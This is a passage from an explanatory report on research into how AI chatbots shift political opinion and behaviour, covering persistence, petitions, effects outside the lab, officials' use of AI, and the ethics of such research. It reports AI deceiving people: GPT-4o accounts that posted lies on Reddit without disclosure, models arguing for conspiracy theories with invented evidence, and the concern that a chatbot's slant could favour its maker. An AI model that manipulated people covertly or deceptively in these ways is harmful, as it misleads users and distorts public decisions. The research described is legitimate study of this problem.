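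The experiment can't test whether the same holds for new issues. The covert chatbot argued against a view the person already had, while many people have no view on a new issue. Interest in a new issue can also rise suddenly. Few people in Massachusetts would have asked a chatbot about legalising psilocybin in an ordinary eight weeks, but many more might have done so in the week before they voted on it.

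### How long the change lasts

Some of the covert arguments in Kalla's experiment may have been weeks old by the end, while the overt conversation came after the weeks of ordinary use. Part of the gap could therefore be because the effect of the covert arguments had faded.

In the 707-issue study by Hackenburg and colleagues, between 36 and 42 per cent of the opinion change remained a month after people had talked with GPT-4o. A shift of about 10 points had shrunk to about 4, which is a little over half the immediate effect of reading a single 200-word message by the same model.

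Even if all of Kalla's covert arguments were a month old and had faded to 40 per cent of their original effect, the final shift of 0.034 standard deviations would have started at about 0.085. That is less than a quarter of 0.36, so fading at this rate can't explain most of the gap.

Effects have lasted for weeks in other experiments too. Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, tested chatbots on the Ukraine war and immigration policy. In the first of two experiments, the chatbots reduced polarisation by 20 percentage points, and the effects persisted for a month. These were familiar issues, however, and weak opinions generally fade sooner than strong ones, so persistence could easily be below 36 per cent on an issue people had never considered before the conversation.

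*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* measured how confident people were in their views. Participants discussed issues such as housing and immigration with an AI that tried to strengthen or weaken their views, or they had a non-political conversation. The political conversations lowered people's confidence for up to 21 days, but there was no evidence that they could raise it.

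If that also holds for emerging issues, a chatbot could give someone an opinion but not make them sure of it. But people who have only just formed an opinion have little confidence to lose, so they may respond differently from people with long-held views on immigration.

Fading matters less when people will decide soon. If a voter asks an AI about a ballot question on Sunday and votes on Tuesday, any change in opinion has to last only two days to affect the vote.

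### Signing petitions and giving money

Kalla's experiment measured attitudes, which are only a proxy for behaviour. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, measured behaviour itself in two experiments with 14,779 British adults. AI models tried to persuade people to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, democratic reform and animal welfare. A control group talked with an AI about a non-political topic.

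To count as having signed, people had to visit a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition. They could also give money to that organisation or direct a donation to another charity.

| Outcome | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Signed the petition | +12.8 points | +19.7 points |
| Directed a donation to the organisation, not another charity | +11.3 points | +6.1 points |
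| Share of a bonus payment donated | +4.9 points | not measured |

The extra money in the last row came to about 8 pence per person. People in the first experiment could also click up to 100 times to raise more for the organisation. The AI added only 2.3 clicks, and this effect was no longer significant when the researchers left out a petition on child poverty.

The rise in signing is striking because opinions changed so little. In the second experiment, support for the petition rose by 0.15 standard deviations. The researchers found no correlation between the two effects, so versions of the AI that changed attitudes more did not tend to produce more signatures.

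The correlations are imprecise because they are calculated across only 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment (r = 0.05) and eight persuasion strategies in the second (r = 0.18), not across thousands of individual people. With so few data points, either result could occur even if the true correlation were around 0.5.

Comparing the AI's instructions provides more convincing evidence. In the first experiment, telling the AI to provide information about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other instructions. But it raised signing by about 12 points, compared with 13 for the others. In the second experiment, providing information increased signing the least, by 16.2 points. Letting the AI combine several techniques, including helping people plan when to act and asking for small commitments first, increased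 it the most, by 23.7 points.

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues also found that attitudes changed mostly among people who hadn't supported the petition, while signing rose mostly among people who already had. The AI seems to have persuaded some people and mobilised others. An emerging issue may have few supporters to mobilise, so signing could rise less than it did for nuclear disarmament, and even a large change of opinion might produce very little action.

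Kalla found a small effect on attitudes, but that doesn't rule out a larger effect on behaviour. In the inflation experiment, the AI's advice changed how people's expectations affected their spending but left their understanding of inflation largely unchanged. The AI generally recommended cutting back, which a household can do straight away. A chatbot that gave someone a link to a petition might likewise affect their behaviour more than their attitudes.

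The petition experiments don't show how often AI would persuade people to act in ordinary use. Participants were paid to talk with the AI, and signing a petition takes little effort. The researchers suggest that the main obstacle to such persuasion may be getting people to engage with the AI at all.

### The missing evidence outside experiments

In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026), who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, also argues that it is hard to get people's attention and harder still to change a view they already hold. People often have no view on an emerging issue, so the difficulty of changing their minds mostly disappears. Getting their attention may be harder, though, since few people will stop to read about something they have never heard of.

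Simon accepts that AI has made persuasion very cheap, at least in theory. Chen and colleagues' *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), which Simon cites, estimates that persuading one voter costs between $48 and $75 with a language model and about $100 with traditional campaigning, including the cost of reaching people. In the paper's experiments, chatbots did no better than campaign videos of 30 to 60 seconds. Newer models have beaten such videos, which should lower the cost per persuaded voter, but a campaign still has to pay to contact the people who ignore it.

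Tadepalli argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026) that if AI is better than expert persuaders, its effects should be visible in elections and on social media. During the 2026 American midterms, one campaign used AI chatbots to text voters. Only 1.7 per cent of the people it targeted replied, and 10 to 20 per cent of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more.

An hour is a demanding standard, because conversations in the 707-issue study lasted about nine minutes on average. But even if every reply had led to a conversation as persuasive as those, which moved opinion by 9.4 points, average opinion among the targeted voters would have changed by less than 0.2 points.

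Tadepalli's other election evidence is weaker. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, and Republicans accounted for about 90 per cent of that. Republicans then lost badly, and polls had underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. Tadepalli takes this as a sign that the advertisements didn't produce a late swing. But Republicans might have lost by more without them, and the failure of AI-generated advertisements doesn't show much about how chatbots influence voters who ask them questions.

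Covert influence campaigns also seem to have achieved little. OpenAI's first report on the subject described five operations that used its models, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such operations spread. However, OpenAI had caught these operations, and a successful one might be harder to detect. In another of Tadepalli's examples, this one about AI policy, hundreds of fake accounts argued that the chip maker Nvidia should be free to sell to China. Tadepalli doubts that they changed anyone's mind, though this is a guess.

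Tadepalli calls the experiments "easy-mode persuasion" because participants have agreed to pay attention and tend to trust the AI. These conditions are a good reason not to use the experiments to predict the effect of a campaign text. They matter less when a person starts the conversation, since that person is paying attention and may trust the chatbot.

Critics can weaken trust in a model by calling it biased. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. A short warning that the model was biased against the person's party reduced ChatGPT's persuasive effect by 28 per cent. People who saw the warning argued back more, but most of the effect remained.

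Linch, who writes for the research organisation Forethought, partly agrees with the sceptics in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (2026). Linch gives more weight to the lack of visible effects than to the experiments, and places current AI's persuasiveness between that of an average person and an average professional persuader. But Linch suspects that experiments can understate what AI could do, partly because ethical rules limit what researchers can let it say.

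On r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum, people post their opinions and invite others to argue against them. When contractors rated GPT-4o's arguments in an OpenAI test modelled on the forum, the model scored at about the 78th percentile of human writers. Researchers in Zurich later used GPT-4o on the forum itself without telling users, and their accounts reached about the 98th percentile at changing people's minds. Some of the comments they posted contained lies, such as a claim to be a trauma counsellor.

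The two percentiles measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show how much the lying helped. The users had also come to the forum to hear opposing arguments, so the result is some evidence that covert AI persuasion can work outside a survey when people seek them out, a possibility that Kalla's average can't rule out.

AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) lists other reported uses of AI influence, including extremist recruitment and false identities that help state-linked workers get jobs at Western companies. AISI notes that these examples don't show how effective the influence is. They also differ from influence on public opinion, because someone with a false identity needs to fool only one employer.

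More capable models might reach more people. Linch (2026), in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, expects that AI could soon become better at social influence than any human. Better arguments alone would not have reached the 98 per cent of voters who never answered the campaign's texts, but Linch also counts capturing attention and building relationships as part of persuasion. A system with those skills might overcome the obstacle that Simon and Tadepalli describe.

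## Stand-in or direct measurement: interpretation and research ethics

Kalla's field experiment suggests that a laboratory study can measure an effect correctly and still be a poor guide to everyday influence. How much this matters depends on how the result will be used.

The ranked-choice voting experiment, for example, directly measured how far a slanted AI moves opinion on that issue. A researcher could also use the result as a stand-in to estimate how far a slanted AI would move opinion on abortion.

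Researchers can use AI's effect on weak opinions as a stand-in for its effect on strong ones only if they know how to convert one into the other, and nobody has found a stable conversion rate. In the experiments by Lin and colleagues, a rate based on psychedelics and the US presidential race would have predicted a gap of about 3 points in the Canadian and Polish elections, but the actual gap was about 10.

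Ranking models by persuasiveness is easier, because only their order has to stay the same across issues. If one model is more persuasive than another on space exploration, it will probably also be more persuasive on abortion. But the order could change if one model is better at supplying new facts and the other is better at answering objections people already hold.

A direct measurement needs no conversion. But the participants, the message and the way people come across it all have to resemble real use.

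The measured effect of AI on opinion can depend a good deal on who participates. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory with an AI that argued for or against it. People who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, while frequent users of AI were harder to persuade. People who ask a chatbot political questions at home probably trust AI and use it often, so an experiment on ordinary adults could overstate or understate AI's effect on these users.

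Hewitt and colleagues used more realistic messages than most researchers. They gave the chatbots that discussed policy only one hidden instruction, which was not to reveal their model name or company. This kept people's feelings about particular companies out of the results, but participants also couldn't take the maker's interests into account when reading an answer about how chatbots should behave.

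Exposure is the hardest condition to reproduce. For *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, 12 academics and campaign practitioners estimated how much of a video's effect in a survey would remain if the video ran as an unskippable YouTube advertisement. Their median estimate was 14 per cent, and the estimates ranged from 1 to 60 per cent.

In the paper, whether chatbots or videos look cheaper depends on this number, which is a guess about real-world exposure even though the experiments included more than 10,000 people. The researchers cautiously assumed that videos would keep 1 per cent of their effect and chatbots all of theirs, which made chatbots look cheaper. With the median answer of 14 per cent, the cost of persuading one voter by video falls from $100 to about $7, well below the lowest estimate for chatbots.

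### Exposure, effect and persistence

The total influence of an AI system on an issue is roughly:

**people exposed × average effect × share persisting**

If the effect is the change in the percentage of people who support a proposal, the result is the net number of people whose position is different when it counts. Most of the experiments described so far measured only the middle term. The table below uses invented numbers to show how much the other two terms can matter.

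| Invented case | People exposed | Average effect | Share persisting | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar issue, ordinary month | 2,000,000 | 1 point | 50% | 10,000 people |
| New issue, ordinary month | 50,000 | 10 points | 20% | 1,000 people |
| New issue, week before a vote | 1,000,000 | 10 points | 80% | 80,000 people |

In an ordinary month, the small effect on the familiar issue changes ten times as many minds as the large effect on the new one. Before a vote, the effect on the new issue changes more minds, because twenty times as many people ask the AI about it and they vote before most of the effect has faded. This happens even though the AI is no more persuasive than before.

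Multiplying averages in this way assumes that the three terms are unrelated. If the people who ask about a new issue are also the easiest to persuade, the total will be larger than the formula gives. The result is also a net figure, so two popular chatbots that lean in opposite directions could change many people's minds and still leave the total at zero.

AI companies could estimate the first term from their records of what people ask. Without that estimate, a researcher who finds a 10-point effect on an emerging issue can't tell whether AI changed a thousand opinions or eighty thousand.

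### Whether governments follow opinion on quiet issues

Even a large change in opinion may have no effect on policy if few people are watching the issue. Culpepper (2012) sums up a book on the subject in *Business Power and Democratic Politics* with the line "business power goes down as political salience goes up." Salience means how much the public cares about an issue. When it is low, governments tend to leave technical questions to committees of experts, many of whom work for companies or were appointed by them. Culpepper (2021) argues in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* that voters can influence a government only when it thinks they are paying attention.

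Evidence from the American states partly supports this. Lax and Phillips (2012), in *The Democratic Deficit in the States*, estimated public support for 39 policies in each state and found that policy matched the majority's view only half the time. But policy was also highly responsive to opinion, meaning that a state was more likely to have a policy if more of its people wanted it.

Both findings can be true if a bare majority is rarely enough to get a policy adopted. Suppose states adopted a policy only once two-thirds of the public supported it. More popular policies would then be more common, but states would go against the majority on every policy with between 50 and 66 per cent support. *Democratic deficit on salient issues*, a follow-up covering seven health and immigration policies, found that states were more likely to bring policy into line with opinion when the majority was large.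 It also notes that Lax and Phillips found that policy matched opinion more closely on salient issues.

A chatbot that moved support for an obscure rule from 48 to 52 per cent would probably not change the law, even though a majority would now support the rule. A move from 60 to 70 per cent might matter more.

Culpepper's argument also suggests a kind of influence that persuasion experiments could miss. A company that benefits from quiet politics gains if people lose interest in an issue, even if none of them change sides. For example, a chatbot could help its maker by making liability for AI developers sound like a dull matter for lawyers. To detect this, researchers would have to ask people after the conversation how much they care about the issue, as well as which side they take.

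The simplest of the three main replies to the objection is that voters sometimes decide the law themselves. Matsusaka (2024) studied 32 laws in nine states where citizens can force a public vote by collecting signatures. Across 4,094 legislative votes, lawmakers sided with the majority in their district 66 per cent of the time. A public vote can overrule them in the other cases, so opinion can matter even when lawmakers ignore it.

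Framing can influence such votes too. Culpepper describes a Swiss ballot proposal for an inheritance tax, which business associations said would kill small and medium-sized firms. The press repeated this claim, which helped turn the public against the tax. Businesses lost other Swiss votes, on immigration and executive pay, so a united campaign by an interested party doesn't always succeed. Most emerging issues never reach a ballot, and those that do attract campaigns that make them more familiar.

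The second reply is that a quiet issue can become prominent. *Quiet politics* (2011), a review of Culpepper's book, gives the example of conflicts of interest at accounting firms, a dull subject until the Enron scandal. Businesses then lost much of their power to shape the rules. Data centres have recently become prominent too. But people hear many new arguments when this happens, so an opinion they took from a chatbot a year earlier may not survive. This reply depends on effects lasting much longer than the month or so over which researchers have usually measured them.

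Officials also use AI, so a slant in its answers can affect policy without first changing public opinion. Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026) reports a survey of 2,060 American federal policymakers and senior staff. In it, 27 per cent said that AI informs their perspective on a topic, up from 17 per cent in 2025, and 42 per cent listed background research on policies and issues among their main uses. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes congressional staff who use chatbots to prepare questions for hearings and draft amendments. One staffer pasted a chatbot's answer, including its time stamp, into the public record of a defence bill.

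State and local officials also consult chatbots about policy. *GovChat* collected 3,216 of their conversations through public records requests, and about a fifth were for policy analysis. Some officials left judgments that depended on values to the chatbots. About 19 per cent of the chatbots' legal citations contained errors, which suggests that nobody should rely on the answers without checking them.

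AI can also affect what officials believe the public wants. According to Stokel-Walker's *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (2026), a British government tool called Consult took about two hours to sort more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry into themes, and experts then spent 22 hours checking the results. If such a tool gave too little weight to one kind of complaint, the government could misjudge public opinion even though no one's opinion had changed.

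This third reply is the most convincing for issues that get almost no public attention. A staff member who has to write a memo on open weights by Friday may know as little about the subject as a member of the public, and what that person writes matters far more. But someone who says that AI "informs" their perspective has not necessarily been persuaded by it, and officials also hear from lobbyists, colleagues and experts. Measuring the effect directly would require an experiment on people who write policy, but nearly all the participants so far have been ordinary adults.

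### Which changes of opinion are harmful

Even an influence on policy isn't necessarily bad. When a person learns how ranked-choice voting works and decides to support it, they have changed their mind in a way that is good for democracy. A persuasion effect measures only how much people's opinions changed, so it can't distinguish this kind of change from an equally large one caused by a lie.

Hewitt and colleagues tried to separate good influence from bad by using deliberative polls, the public discussion events mentioned earlier, as a standard. The political scientist James Fishkin developed these polls at Stanford in the 1980s. Organisers survey a random sample of the public before and after the discussions. People who disagree about taxes might still agree that such discussions are a fair way to change someone's mind.

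The researchers took the experiment's 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls, held between 2019 and 2023 with 2,460 participants in total. For each proposal, they compared the average opinion change in the poll with the average change after a conversation with a chatbot. The two were positively related, both for proposals on established political issues (p = 0.02) and for those on chatbots (p = 0.01). People who had talked with a chatbot about travel showed no such pattern, so discussing the issue seems to explain it.

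But the chatbots did not bring people closer together. In the deliberative polls on political issues, the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10. After the chatbot conversations, it grew by 0.03, which could easily be chance. The overall spread of opinions fell in the polls. It rose slightly after the conversations, but not significantly more than in the control group (p = 0.07). Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may tell people what they want to hear more than political opponents do, but they didn't test this.

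A similar pattern of change doesn't show that the chatbots were unbiased, because correlation ignores any shift that is the same for every proposal. If a chatbot raised support for all 65 proposals by an extra point, the correlation with the deliberative polls wouldn't change. The chatbots could also have moved people in the same direction for worse reasons. Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, in *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, acknowledge that a model might use faulty arguments or present only one side. They recommend combining their test with others that check whether people come to believe true things and whether the model represents different viewpoints fairly. They treat a zero or negative correlation as a warning sign, but don't want developers to aim for a perfect one.

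The polls also have limits as a standard. The choice of what to include in the briefing materials can frame an issue. The proposals on chatbots came from the Meta Community Forum, and Meta makes one of the six models in the experiment. There is no sign that this affected the results, but a forum with no ties to a company would be a more reassuring standard for judging the models' answers about chatbots.

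A deliberative poll takes time to organise, so a new issue may not have had one. Old polls also go out of date. Hewitt and colleagues left out many proposals, including some on immigration, because the relevant information had changed within a few years, and they expect information about AI to change quickly too. Their test is therefore hardest to use on new issues, where people have the least to compare a chatbot's answer with.

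Some of the chatbot proposals come close to the question of AI companions, such as the proposal that chatbots should offer only friendly companionship and not romantic relationships. If a company sold romantic companions and its model moved people against that proposal while a deliberative poll moved them towards it, that would be good reason to investigate. Hewitt and colleagues find differences that benefit the model's maker especially worrying.

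### When the experiment influences opinion

Anthropic considered little-debated topics fairly safe because one argument was unlikely to change what anyone does. That reasoning holds up well if the topics are only a stand-in, but it is weaker if opinions on them matter in their own right, because the researchers are then causing the influence they want to measure. If an effect is large and lasting enough to be a concern when a chatbot causes it, it is also a concern when a study causes it in participants.

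Experiments usually have too few participants to affect a vote. Giving opposing arguments to different people also limits the overall effect. In the Massachusetts experiment, the AI moved strong opponents of Question 4 towards Yes and strong supporters towards No. If about half of each group talked with the persuasive AI, the average for all 501 participants moved by well under one point. But a small average shift does not protect individual participants, who may have moved by 11 points or more a few days before voting.

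Researchers can try to undo an experiment's effect on individuals by debriefing them, which means explaining afterwards what it did and correcting anything misleading. Costello and colleagues offer unusually good evidence on how well this works. They asked participants to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and kept only those who put its chance of being true between 25 and 75 out of 100. This made the comparison between the two directions fairer, since committed believers and committed sceptics differ in many other ways.

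In the first three of the four experiments, people talked with versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The table shows how their belief in the theory changed.

| Version of GPT-4o | AI argued for the theory | AI argued against it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed, allowed to invent evidence | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard, allowed to invent evidence | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard, told to use only true claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |

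Everyone who had heard the case for a theory then read a notice that the AI might have used false information, and had a second conversation in which a fresh copy of GPT-4o rebutted the false claims from the first. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, leaving people 5.8 points below where they had started. In the second experiment, they ended 3.2 points below. One participant's belief that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour rose from 49 to 99 after the first conversation, then fell to 10 after the correction.

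The correction worked in the short term. But people gave their final rating right after it, so the experiments don't show whether the false belief later came back. The rating also covered only the theory they had discussed. In the first experiment, hearing the case for one theory had raised people's belief in others and their trust in AI. Costello and colleagues measured both effects only before the correction, so we don't know whether the correction reversed them.

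Debriefing people is harder when the issue is a policy. Fact-checking classified 91 per cent of the conspiracy theories as false, so it did no harm that people ended up believing them less than before. But a correction that left people 5.8 points less favourable to ranked-choice voting than they had been at the start would be a second unwanted influence. A list of corrections also can't fix an argument whose individual claims are all true. The AI still raised belief in conspiracy theories when it was told to use only true claims, partly by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out context.

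After an experiment on policy, people therefore need the arguments they didn't hear. Researchers could give everyone a balanced message, such as the official voter guide that Ash and colleagues used in California. Even a balanced message may not have a neutral effect, since the two balanced paragraphs about nanotechnology may have pushed people with different values apart. To check whether the experiment's influence remained, researchers could survey participants again after the balanced message and compare them with a control group that had read only that message. If the two groups still differed, the influence would have lasted.

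Researchers can also invent the issue. Nobody can vote on a fictional tax, nobody has heard arguments about it beforehand, and researchers can make it as unfamiliar as they like. Fictional issues therefore suit studies that compare models or test whether weak opinions move more. But the results can only be a stand-in, because a made-up issue has no real public opinion to measure. Fictional issues may also affect real opinions. Reading about a forgotten strike in Seattle slightly changed people's views on strikes in general, and a persuasive case against a fictional tax could similarly change their views on taxes in general.

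In their fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues wanted to know whether people would spread a conspiracy theory after hearing the case for it. They thought it unethical to encourage real posts, so they asked people to write mock posts and say how likely they would be to share them. Three of the four models raised belief by 16 to 23 points, but the share of people willing to post in favour of the theory rose by only 4 to 9 points, and none of the rises in willingness to post was statistically significant. The fourth model, GPT-5.2, mostly argued against the theories despite its instructions. These results are mildly reassuring about both chatbots and experiments, since participants who change their minds may not pass the new view on. But people may be less cautious about sharing an opinion on a voting system, because being wrong about it would be less embarrassing.

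When a study uses a real ballot question, its timing can give participants some protection. Researchers could study ranked-choice voting in a state with no vote on it planned, follow up with participants a month later, and then give them both sides. Participants would have time to hear other views before any vote. However, the measurement would be less direct, because people without a vote coming up have less reason to pay attention to what the AI tells them.
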